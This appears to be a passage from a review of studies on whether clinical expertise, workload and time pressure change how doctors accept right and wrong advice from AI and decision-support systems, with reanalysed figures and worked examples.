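An X-ray that is routine for a radiologist may be hard for an emergency physician, so working outside one's speciality can make a case harder. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor judged eight X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but half of the doctors believed they came from an AI system and the rest believed they came from an experienced radiologist.

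Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors were 37.5 points more accurate. The two groups clearly differed in how they used the advice, so these similar gaps don't establish that expertise gave no protection. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Response | Radiologists | Other doctors |
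|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong advice rejected, on average | about 50% | about 38% |
| Right advice accepted, on average | about 90% | about 75% |

Radiologists rejected wrong advice about 13 points more often and accepted right advice about 15 points more often. These differences almost cancel out in the accuracy gap, but they suggest that the radiologists were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice.

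As in the Cologne mammography experiment, nobody worked without advice. When the advice was wrong, the researchers also counted any rejection of it as correct, whatever the doctor suggested instead. The 50% is therefore how often the radiologists rejected wrong advice, and their true accuracy may have been lower.

Speciality had a clearer effect than seniority. Radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall, but within either group, none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Most participants were under 35, so the experiment provides little evidence about doctors late in their careers.

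The effect of wrong advice did not always increase with difficulty. On one of the hardest X-rays, doctors did fairly badly whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice made a large difference on two X-rays where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lung, places that doctors often overlook. Knowing about these places can help a radiologist catch wrong advice only if she checks them.

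The experiment also helps answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's question of whether a colleague's mistake would do as much damage as a machine's. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a radiologist, even though the radiologists in the study rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality.

In a second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave doctors only correct advice and varied whether the X-ray carried a mark showing where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Accuracy among radiologists rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

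However, the mark seemed to help radiologists much more on the hardest X-ray than on the others. This fits the idea that experts depend more on advice when their own evidence is weak. But the result comes from a single X-ray on which the advice was correct, so it doesn't show that experts would accept a misleading mark on a hard case. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar result from another study, in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI system was uncertain.

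Wrong advice can also seem less harmful when clinicians work outside their speciality, because their unaided accuracy may already be too low to fall much further. This floor effect may have occurred among the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study of skin disease.

### Older diagnostic software on hard cases

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested 72 final-year medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty physicians in internal medicine on deliberately hard cases. Between 1995 and 1998, each participant worked through nine of 36 cases based on real patients, first alone and then with one of two programs that suggested possible diagnoses.

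The correct diagnosis appeared on participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before they used the software and 45.4% afterwards. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117. Those 117 cases are 6% of all cases, the lowest of Goddard's early rates of harmful reversals, but 15% of the 764 cases in which participants had the correct diagnosis at first. Even 15% may understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 764 cases include some in which the program's suggestions were correct.

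Students' diagnoses improved more than residents' and faculty's, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). So the more experienced physicians did not become as dependent on the software as students, even though the cases were hard for everyone. But the improvement is net of correct diagnoses that were dropped, so students may have added more correct diagnoses, or they may have dropped fewer because they had fewer to begin with. Friedman and colleagues' count of dropped diagnoses combines all three groups, so it can't show whether faculty resisted the programs' mistakes better.

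### Wrong advice and missing advice

Experts still seem less prone to commission errors than non-experts on hard images. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists rejected wrong advice about 13 points more often than other doctors. The Swedish eardrum photographs with wrong advice were also hard, and the most experienced doctors abandoned a smaller share of their correct answers on them than students did. Neither experiment compared how experts responded to wrong advice on easy and hard images, so the experts' advantage may well be larger on easy ones.

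Experts may lose most of their advantage in avoiding omission errors when cases are hard. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment and Taib and colleagues' 2026 study, qualified readers missed many more of the cancers that the software failed to mark when they used it than when they didn't, but neither study included novices. Povyakalo and colleagues compared readers of different skill levels, and the six best seemed to lose their lead on the hardest cancers. It is possible, but unproven, that software harms experts more than novices.

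To test for a reversal, researchers could identify the most skilled readers on one set of mammograms and measure the software's effect on another, as Yu and colleagues did with chest X-rays. The second set would need to include enough hard cancers that the software had missed, and enough of the less skilled readers would need to be able to find some of them unaided. Otherwise, a floor effect could again make the experts look more vulnerable.

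## Do workload and time pressure make skilled clinicians more dependent?

Time pressure probably makes skilled clinicians rely slightly more on a machine's advice, but it is unclear whether they also accept more wrong advice. The main experiment, on pathologists, can't show whether experience still protects clinicians in a hurry. The best evidence on heavier workloads comes from medical students, who showed no more automation bias when they had more drugs to check.

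### Four kinds of pressure

Different kinds of workload may affect checking differently. Time pressure, which means having less time for a case than one would normally take, should cut checks short, especially slow ones such as looking up a drug. Multitasking, or switching between several jobs, should lead clinicians to skip some checks altogether because their attention is elsewhere. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues wrote that the prevailing view in human factors research was that automation bias occurs only when people multitask, although some experiments had found it in people with a single task.

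Mental load is the amount of information a clinician has to hold in mind and combine. It is higher for a patient who needs eight medicines than for one who needs three, even without time pressure. An overloaded clinician may look at the right information without understanding what it means. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, notes that overload can promote default thinking over conscious analysis, and the answer on the screen is an easy default.

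Fatigue builds up over a shift, so a tired clinician may check an aid's advice less even when there is time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) wrote in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to the state of the person using the aid.

It isn't clear how workload and time pressure should affect experts' advantage in catching errors. A deadline should have little effect if experts recognise wrong answers at a glance, but it could remove much of their advantage if they rely on knowing how to investigate doubtful cases.

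### Pathologists against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, of whom 25 were qualified pathologists and 15 had over fifteen years' experience. The experts made tumour-cell estimates in two rounds, first unaided and then with the AI model. In each round, they judged ten images at their own pace and ten against a 10-second countdown.

| Measure | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
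|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Harmful reversals | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error after a harmful reversal | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Normalised weight given to the model's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Harmful reversals were no more frequent with the countdown, but 19 in each condition is too few to rule out an effect. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so time pressure could have raised the true rate from 7% to nearly 11%.

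Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the reversals more severe, because the final estimates were further from the truth. They had too few cases for a significance test and present this result as descriptive. The errors varied so much that the difference of 8.4 points has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so chance could easily explain it. A right answer here meant correctly deciding whether a sample contained at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold leads to the wrong decision however far off it is. The size of the error would matter more in a laboratory that uses the same estimate for several tests with different minimums.

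With the timed and untimed images combined, the model did not clearly improve that decision. It led to 29 corrections of wrong answers and 38 harmful reversals, although it reduced the average error.

There is better evidence that pathologists relied on the model more under time pressure. The normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The change is small in practice. A pathologist whose own estimate is 20% when the model's is 60% would move about 2.4 percentage points further towards the model. In a separate regression, the model's influence on the final estimate similarly rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the influence of the pathologist's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

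### Is it wrong to rely more when rushed?

Relying more on advice under time pressure can be sensible, because hurried judgements are less accurate and the machine's estimate is not affected by the countdown. If the clinician's errors and the machine's are independent and neither consistently over- or underestimates, the best weight to give the machine is:

best weight = (clinician's typical error)² ÷ [(clinician's typical error)² + (machine's typical error)²]

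Suppose the model's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as the pathologists' average error without a time limit. The pathologists should then have given the model a weight of 0.50. With the time limit, their error rose to 15.3 points, so the best weight would be 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues observed the same increase of 0.06. The exact match is a coincidence, since the model's error here is invented, but the pathologists' greater reliance on the model was not necessarily a mistake.

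Across both time conditions, the model's estimate had an influence of 0.74 on the final answer when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this contrast could be due to regression to the mean rather than good judgement, because a pathologist whose first estimate was far off by chance would probably come closer to the truth, and so to an accurate model, on a second look anyway. The analysis also doesn't separate timed from untimed images, so it leaves open the important question of whether time pressure made pathologists less able to tell good estimates from bad ones.

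### Did experience still protect the pathologists?

More experienced pathologists relied on the model less. Rosbach and colleagues estimated how the normalised weight varied with experience and with confidence in each round:

predicted weight = 0.51 − 0.06 × experience − 0.03 × unaided confidence + 0.08 × aided confidence

Experience runs from 0 (under five years) to 3 (over fifteen years), and confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 4 (completely confident). For pathologists who give the middle confidence rating in both rounds, the formula predicts a weight of 0.61 for one with under five years' experience and 0.43 for one with over fifteen. If the model's estimate were 40 points from their own, the less experienced pathologist would move about 24 points towards it and the more experienced one about 17.

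The coefficient for experience has a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to −0.02, so it is fairly certain to be negative. But only two participants had under five years' experience, so the prediction for beginners is mostly extrapolated from differences among more senior people. Lower reliance also doesn't show better resistance to errors, because the formula counts good and bad advice together.

The link with unaided confidence is weaker (p = 0.050). Higher confidence in the aided round was associated with more reliance. The model's output may have reassured pathologists and made them less critical, or they may have felt more confident because they had ended up agreeing with it. They rated their confidence after giving their estimate, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the model's help.

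The study doesn't show whether experience still protected anyone under time pressure, because Rosbach and colleagues left the countdown out of this formula and analysed it separately. Each step up in experience might have reduced the weight by 0.06 both with and without the countdown, or by 0.12 without it and not at all with it, which would give about the same average. Because the participants' data are public, other researchers could add a term for how the effect of experience changes under the countdown, but a sample with so few junior pathologists might not give a clear answer.

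### More drugs to check

Lyell and colleagues varied the workload rather than the time in a prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. A simple scenario had three medicines to prescribe and a complex one had eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies that could make a drug dangerous. In some of the simple scenarios, the system interrupted students while they read the drug reference and made them calculate a dose before they could continue.

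| Scenario | Missed the dangerous drug, no software | Missed it, faulty software | Withheld a safe drug, no software | Withheld it, faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three medicines, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Neither the extra medicines nor the interruptions increased the harm from faulty software. In the simple scenarios, students missed the dangerous drug 33 percentage points more often with faulty software than with none, and 27 points more often in the complex ones.

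However, this was a weak test of difficulty. Students without software missed the dangerous drug almost as often among three medicines as among eight, so the longer list may not have made it much harder to spot. The interruptions were also mild. Students could take as long as they liked to resume, and their half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen. A doctor who leaves a prescription to attend to another patient may find it harder to remember where they were.

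A second analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018, looked at the students' mental load. According to the third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), students found the complex scenarios more demanding, but those who missed dangerous drugs had experienced a lower load than those who caught them.

This isn't surprising, because mental load depends on a person's effort as well as on the task. A student who checks each medicine against the patient's allergies and test results will find the task more demanding than one who waits for an alert. Low load may therefore mean that the student is relying on the software instead of checking. Researchers can't use a clinician's reported load to measure how much pressure she was under unless they also know how hard she tried.

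The system's log of when students opened the drug reference supports this explanation. In scenarios where they used it, they spent an average of 34% of their time reading it when they had no software, 27% when the software was faulty and 18% when it was correct. They spent a smaller share of their time on it in complex scenarios (20%) than in simple ones (34%). Complex scenarios took about twice as long but had more than twice as many medicines. These shares and the median completion times imply roughly 18 seconds of reading per medicine in simple scenarios and 8 seconds in complex ones.

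Students were as likely to open the page on the dangerous drug in complex scenarios as in simple ones, so a longer list seems to have shortened their checks without making them skip the important one. Among students who opened the page, 35% still missed the danger when they had no software, and 46% missed it when the software was faulty.

These results may not apply to experienced prescribers. A pharmacist or senior physician will know many dangerous combinations by heart, so a longer list may add little work. But she may also have stopped opening the reference years ago, which would make her more likely to miss a dangerous combination when a drug is unfamiliar.

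### General practitioners and harder prescriptions

Goddard ran a prescribing experiment, published with Roudsari and Wyatt in 2014, in which 26 general practitioners each prescribed for 20 invented patients before and after seeing computer advice that was right 70% of the time. Ten of the cases were of medium difficulty and ten were hard. Goddard had also planned to vary time pressure, but she dropped that condition because too few doctors took part.

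The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% with the advice. Harmful reversals occurred in 5.2% of the 520 cases, or about 27. They were possible only when the advice was wrong and the doctor's first answer was right. The advice was wrong in 156 cases, and the doctors would have been right at first in about half of those, or roughly 79. The rate of harmful reversals where one was possible was therefore about one in three.

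Doctors changed their prescriptions at different rates depending on how difficult the case was. But Lyell and colleagues, describing the 2014 article, report that difficulty had no effect on commission errors, even though the doctors were less accurate on hard cases when they worked alone. Less experienced doctors also changed their prescriptions more often, yet they did not have a higher rate of harmful reversals. They may have changed more of their wrong answers, and so used good advice more. Or the experiment may have missed a real difference, since the 26 doctors made only 27 reversals, about one each. Goddard warns that the small number made the rate hard to analyse.

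### Do people ever rely less under pressure?

Outside medicine, results on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) as evidence that people can rely on automation less when time is short. In its two laboratory experiments, participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, some with an automated aid and some without.

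The main results are about performance, which is only indirect evidence of reliance. When the aid's advice came before the participants' own inspection, time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only among participants who had no aid. So the aid could offset the effect of time pressure, but only if participants had looked for themselves first. Participants with an aid usually did worse than the aid would have done alone, which suggests that they overruled it too often or at the wrong moments.

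Other experiments found that time pressure increases reliance on automation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they had less time, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone. If experts tend to reject good advice, a deadline could improve some of their decisions.

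*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports the most detailed recent experiment. The researchers showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7% of the 2-second pairs and 14.8% of the 10-second pairs.

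On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its original level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The differences between time conditions were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, so this is weak evidence that haste was harmful. As in the pathology experiment, there was a clear increase in reliance but no clear increase in accepted errors. Rare errors make an experiment realistic, but they leave little statistical power to detect an increase in accepted errors, which is the effect that matters most for patients.

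Confidence may partly explain why haste increases reliance. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of cases where they had been guessing and 7% of cases where they had felt sure. If haste leaves people less sure of their first answer, they should switch more often. Experienced clinicians tend to be more confident, so they might switch less often under pressure, whether or not their first answer was right.

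### When checking is the slowest option

The conflicting results make more sense if time pressure mainly discourages checking. A clinician can follow advice, ignore it or check it, and checking usually takes longest. When short of time, she will tend to follow or ignore the advice, whichever is quicker.

Following the advice was quick in the pathology experiment, because the pathologists had to enter a number and the model supplied one. It was also quick in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing system, where students could clear an alert by removing the drug but had to give a reason to override it. But in a clinic, an alert may recommend a test or prompt the doctor to reconsider a plan she has already made. Following that alert takes longer than dismissing it, so time pressure should make doctors rely on it too little.

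Whether a check is worth the time depends on how often it catches something:

minutes per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system is wrong in 5% of cases. A trainee needs two minutes for a check that finds 40% of errors, so she spends 100 minutes for each error she catches. A specialist needs half a minute and finds 80%, so she spends 12.5 minutes. On a busy day, the specialist therefore has much better reason to keep checking. But on a hard case she might need five minutes and find only 40% of errors, or 250 minutes per error caught. By this reasoning, time pressure should reduce experts' checking most on hard cases, where they are already more likely to miss something. None of the experiments above tested this prediction.

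None of those experiments took place in a working clinic either. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on a single image is a poor substitute for a long list of patients. It also doesn't reproduce the conditions of the tenth hour of a shift.

*Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* cites a general practice study by Sittig and colleagues in which physicians were less likely to respond to alerts when they were running late. Over 84% reported running more than 20 minutes behind at least some of the time. The same paper describes a simulation in which 13 general practitioners who had worried about time took about two minutes longer per consultation with a decision support tool, although the general practitioners as a whole did not. As the paper describes them, neither result separates experienced doctors from new ones, so they don't show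 which group is more likely to dismiss a correct alert.

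## Do experts avoid bad advice only by rejecting good advice too?

Some experts do, but it isn't a general rule. In two of the larger experiments, the more expert doctors rejected more wrong advice and accepted more correct advice, so blanket scepticism can't explain their advantage. In two smaller studies, one of ear disease and one of a precancerous condition of the gullet, experts rejected more correct advice than less experienced colleagues did. In the gullet study they seem to have gained nothing by this, because they followed wrong advice about as often as everyone else.

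### Telling scepticism from judgement

The harmful reversal rate alone can't distinguish a consultant who recognises the system's errors from one who rarely changes her mind. Researchers also need to know what she does when she is wrong and the system is right:

useful correction rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

If experts discount all advice, they will change correct answers to wrong ones after bad advice less often than novices, but they will also correct their own mistakes less often after good advice. If experts judge advice better, they will make fewer of these harmful changes and correct their mistakes at least as often as novices do. Experts trusted AI less in most of the attitude studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct, because a doctor can distrust a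 system in general and still recognise when it is right.

In the Swedish eardrum study and the 2021 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the more expert doctors did better than the less expert ones both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. This counts against the idea that experts simply distrust all advice.

### When fewer reversals mean more errors

Rejecting good advice can cause more errors than rejecting bad advice prevents. In a hypothetical example, two specialists are each right on 80 of 100 cases without help. The system is right on 90, and its errors are independent of theirs. The first specialist accepts 80% of useful corrections and 40% of harmful ones. The second is more sceptical and accepts 30% of useful corrections and 10% of harmful ones.

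| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, trusting specialist | Right in the end, sceptical specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Specialist right, system wrong | 8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Specialist wrong, system right | 18 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 91.2 | 84.6 |

The sceptic makes a quarter as many harmful reversals (0.8 compared with 3.2), but she gets 6.6 fewer patients right. She would have got more right, 90, by copying the system every time. She would still have looked like the safer doctor in an experiment that tested only wrong advice.

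She can also look like the better judge of advice, because she is three times as likely to accept a useful correction as a harmful one, while her colleague is only twice as likely. But the system offers 18 useful corrections for every 8 harmful ones, so turning down most of its corrections means missing many useful ones.

### Professors and residents looking at ears

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested something close to this example. Three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 ear images without AI. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images with suggestions from an AI system that was right on 95 of them.

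When the system's suggestion differed from their first answer, professors accepted it 65.8% of the time, senior residents 84.0% and junior residents 79.7%. These figures combine right and wrong suggestions, but the two can be roughly separated using the published counts. The system made five errors, so the three professors could have received wrong advice at most 15 times. They accepted it twice and rejected it for the right answer 11 times, leaving at most two cases in doubt. The same reasoning gives a range for each group.

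| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76–79% | 13–15% | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Senior residents | 90–94% | 20–26% | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Junior residents | 82–85% | 36–53% | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Professors accepted far less wrong advice than junior residents and only slightly less right advice, which looks like better judgement. But they accepted less of both than senior residents, which looks more like scepticism. Senior residents performed much worse than professors before receiving advice, but better afterwards.

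Rejected advice explains only part of that result. The professors also changed 15 correct answers to wrong ones, and in at least 11 of those cases the system had agreed with their first answer. Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to ordinary inconsistency over the three months between readings. Changing correct answers that the system had agreed with lowered the professors' accuracy by at least 3.7 percentage points and the senior residents' by at most 2.2 points.

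Because there were only three professors and five wrong suggestions, one unusual reader or image could change the pattern. The researchers also kept only images on which two specialists agreed, so the set probably contained few of the doubtful cases where an expert's scepticism might have been most useful.

### Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) analyses a trial in which 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, looked for early cancers and precancerous growths in 96 videos of the condition. The trial compared their answers with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas.

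Examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer in 16% of cases (165 of 1,034). The rate was almost the same for experts (16.3%) and non-experts (15.8%). In 154 of those 165 cases, the examiner's first answer had also been wrong, so they missed a chance to correct it.

The published counts also give the two rates needed to test for scepticism.

| Measure | Non-experts | Experts |
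|---|---|---|
| Useful corrections accepted | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Harmful reversals per opportunity | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Correct without AI | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Correct with AI | 74.7% | 73.8% |

Experts accepted fewer useful corrections than non-experts but made just as many harmful reversals, and the AI system eliminated their lead in accuracy. Taken at face value, these results are worse for experts than the hypothesis predicts. But the 10-point difference in useful corrections has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if every decision is treated as independent. The margin for harmful reversals is about 24 points, so experts could have been considerably better or worse than non-experts at resisting wrong advice.

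The researchers instead stress that, when the advice was correct, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct answer to an incorrect one (p = 0.042), and non-experts were significantly more likely to change an incorrect answer to a correct one (also p = 0.042). These are almost certainly the same result, because a single chi-square test on the 97 answers that people changed when the advice was correct gives the same p-value. Experts made 21 of those changes, 5 of them for the worse, and non-experts made 76, 6 of them for the worse.

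That is weak evidence for a claim about experts. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.056. If experts had made one fewer bad change, even the original test would have given a p-value above 0.1.

Those five changes are also doubtful evidence of scepticism. The researchers attribute them to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to trust a machine's advice. But in all five cases the system had agreed with the expert's correct first answer, so a doctor who trusted only herself would have kept it. A simpler explanation, which also fits the professors in the ear study, is that the experts were inconsistent between two viewings.

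The size of the expert group is uncertain too. The paper lists four experts and 18 non-experts, but its decision counts fit six experts and 16 non-experts judging 47 videos each. The two groups weren't very far apart in experience. Experts averaged 15 years of practice and 71 Barrett's cases a year, compared with 10 years and 60 cases for non-experts.

The study gives stronger evidence that examiners as a whole left a lot of good advice unused. The system was right in 85% of cases, while examiners using it were right in about 74%. The researchers suggest that always following the system would have made around 16% more cases correct, but their figure leaves out the 55 cases in which examiners were right and the system was wrong. With those included, the gain would have been about 11 percentage points. When asked why they had disregarded the system, examiners often had no specific reason and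 said that it "did not feel right".

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists combine an AI system's estimates with their own. The paper first circulated in 2023, and its experiments produced the chest X-ray data that Yu and colleagues and Martin later reanalysed. The system was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the system's, but did not make them more accurate on average.

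The researchers describe a radiologist's belief about a finding, such as a shadow on the lung, with this equation:

log odds after advice = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before advice

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combines the two sources perfectly has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she gives the AI too much weight, which they call automation bias whether or not she checked anything.

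The model that best fitted the radiologists had d close to 1 and b below d. For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 9. She should end up 69% sure the finding is there. If her b is 0.5 (an invented value), she multiplies the odds by only 3 and ends up 43% sure, so she may dismiss a finding she ought to report.

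If the radiologists had only given the AI's prediction too little weight, they would still have done better with it than without it, because their judgments would have moved in the right direction, though not far enough. The AI's help made them less accurate in some cases because they also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. A radiologist who is suspicious of a faint shadow, and then sees that the AI gives a somewhat raised probability of disease, may count the same shadow twice. Accuracy fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and also when the radiologists had been confident that a finding was absent.

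Radiologists can therefore give a system too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong, so it would be wrong to assume that underusing its advice protects them from its errors.

The study doesn't show that expertise causes neglect, because all the participants were professional radiologists. Laypeople can be cautious too. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 members of the public to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. After an AI system gave its opinion, they moved their estimates towards it by only 7 percentage points on average, although many had already agreed with it. Two other models of how people revise beliefs predicted the participants' answers better than the one Agarwal and colleagues used, so estimates of neglect may depend partly on the choice of model.

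### Feeling like an expert

How much good advice people reject may depend more on their self-confidence than on their skill. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 online participants eight personal finance problems. An AI system advised one group on every problem. It withheld advice from the other group on two of the middle four problems, and the researchers had told participants that it would advise only when this seemed useful. On the last two problems, it advised everyone and always recommended a sound option that the participant had not chosen.

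The researchers called 115 participants experts because they had rated their own financial skill highly, not because they had any credentials.

| Advice accepted on the last two problems | Self-rated experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| System always advised | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| System sometimes withheld advice | 53.3% | 68.1% |

When the system always gave advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted sound recommendations about half as often as others did. Some of these refusals were harmless, because each problem had two sound options and the participant might already have picked one. But self-rated experts also refused help they needed. When their own choice had been poor, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who sometimes received no advice, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

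The effect of withholding advice depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how well they had chosen without help. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice wears out confident people, who have to keep weighing it against their own opinion. Withholding advice raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 15 percentage points, but in their analysis this burden accounts for only about 2 of those points.

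All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the confident participants would have resisted bad advice any better. They also weren't clinicians, whose confidence is usually better founded.

### When scepticism is the right policy

Scepticism is a mistake in the invented example only because the system is so accurate. If it were right on 60 of the 100 cases instead of 90, it would offer the specialists 12 useful corrections and 32 harmful ones. With the same acceptance rates, the trusting specialist would fall to 76.8 correct answers, worse than working alone, and the sceptic would get 80.4. The trusting specialist does better than the sceptic only if the system is right on more than about 71% of cases. The model that Rainey and colleagues tested on X-rays of the arm and hand was right on 57%.

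A system that does well in its developers' tests can do poorly elsewhere. Yi and colleagues trained theirs on images from a single hospital and warn that it may do less well on other patients and equipment. A specialist who knows that her patients are older or sicker than those in the training data, or come from a different population, has good reason to discount the advice, even if the system's published accuracy is excellent.

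She may also have information that the system lacks. The system used by Agarwal and colleagues had only the X-ray. A shadow on a lung suggests pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Giving radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, while giving them the AI's predictions produced no clear improvement.

Unfamiliarity with a system is a weaker excuse for rejecting its good advice. Suppose a specialist doesn't know whether a new system is good (right on 90% of her cases) or poor (right on 60%). Being sceptical loses her 6.6 correct answers if the system is good and saves her 3.6 if it is poor, so she should be sceptical only if she thinks it is at least 65% likely to be poor. She should then revise her opinion as she learns how often it is right on her own patients.

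Clinicians can also rely little on AI and still judge its advice well. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall but relied more on it when it was correct. In interviews with health professionals for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, senior consultants gave the most detailed criticisms of AI, and many also had the most sophisticated understanding of its possible uses. This finding concerns opinions, not behaviour, but the consultants' criticism doesn't seem to be simple hostility.

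Clinicians who seem to resist advice may also be checking it. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use a system that displayed the data behind its risk predictions. Senior clinicians examined those data more actively and challenged the system's reasoning, while junior ones used the system to structure their own analysis. Accuracy was about the same with and without the system, so the study is better evidence that experienced clinicians check advice than that their checks catch errors.

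## Why would a skilled clinician defer to a machine?

Skilled clinicians may have good reason to defer to a machine, because it may be more accurate than they are. If so, deferring leads to more correct decisions overall, even though it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians also seem to check reliable systems too little, rely on the first suggestion they see and learn little from results that contradict the advice. They may also fear being blamed for overruling a machine that turns out to be right.

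### When deferring is reasonable

Suppose a clinician and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken. The machine's accuracy is *a* and the clinician's is *h*. If their errors are independent, the chance of each combination of right and wrong answers is the product of the two individual chances. The last column assumes the machine is right 95% of the time and the clinician 85%.

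| Machine | Clinician | Share of cases | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | ah | 8,075 |
| Right | Wrong | a(1 − h) | 1,425 |
| Wrong | Right | h(1 − a) | 425 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − a)(1 − h) | 75 |

With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Disagreements therefore make up the two middle rows, and the machine is right in the first of these:

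chance that the machine is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

In the example this is 1,425 ÷ 1,850, or 0.77. If the two accuracies were swapped, it would be 0.23. The result is above one half whenever *a* is greater than *h*, so a clinician with no other information should side with the machine if it is more accurate than she is.

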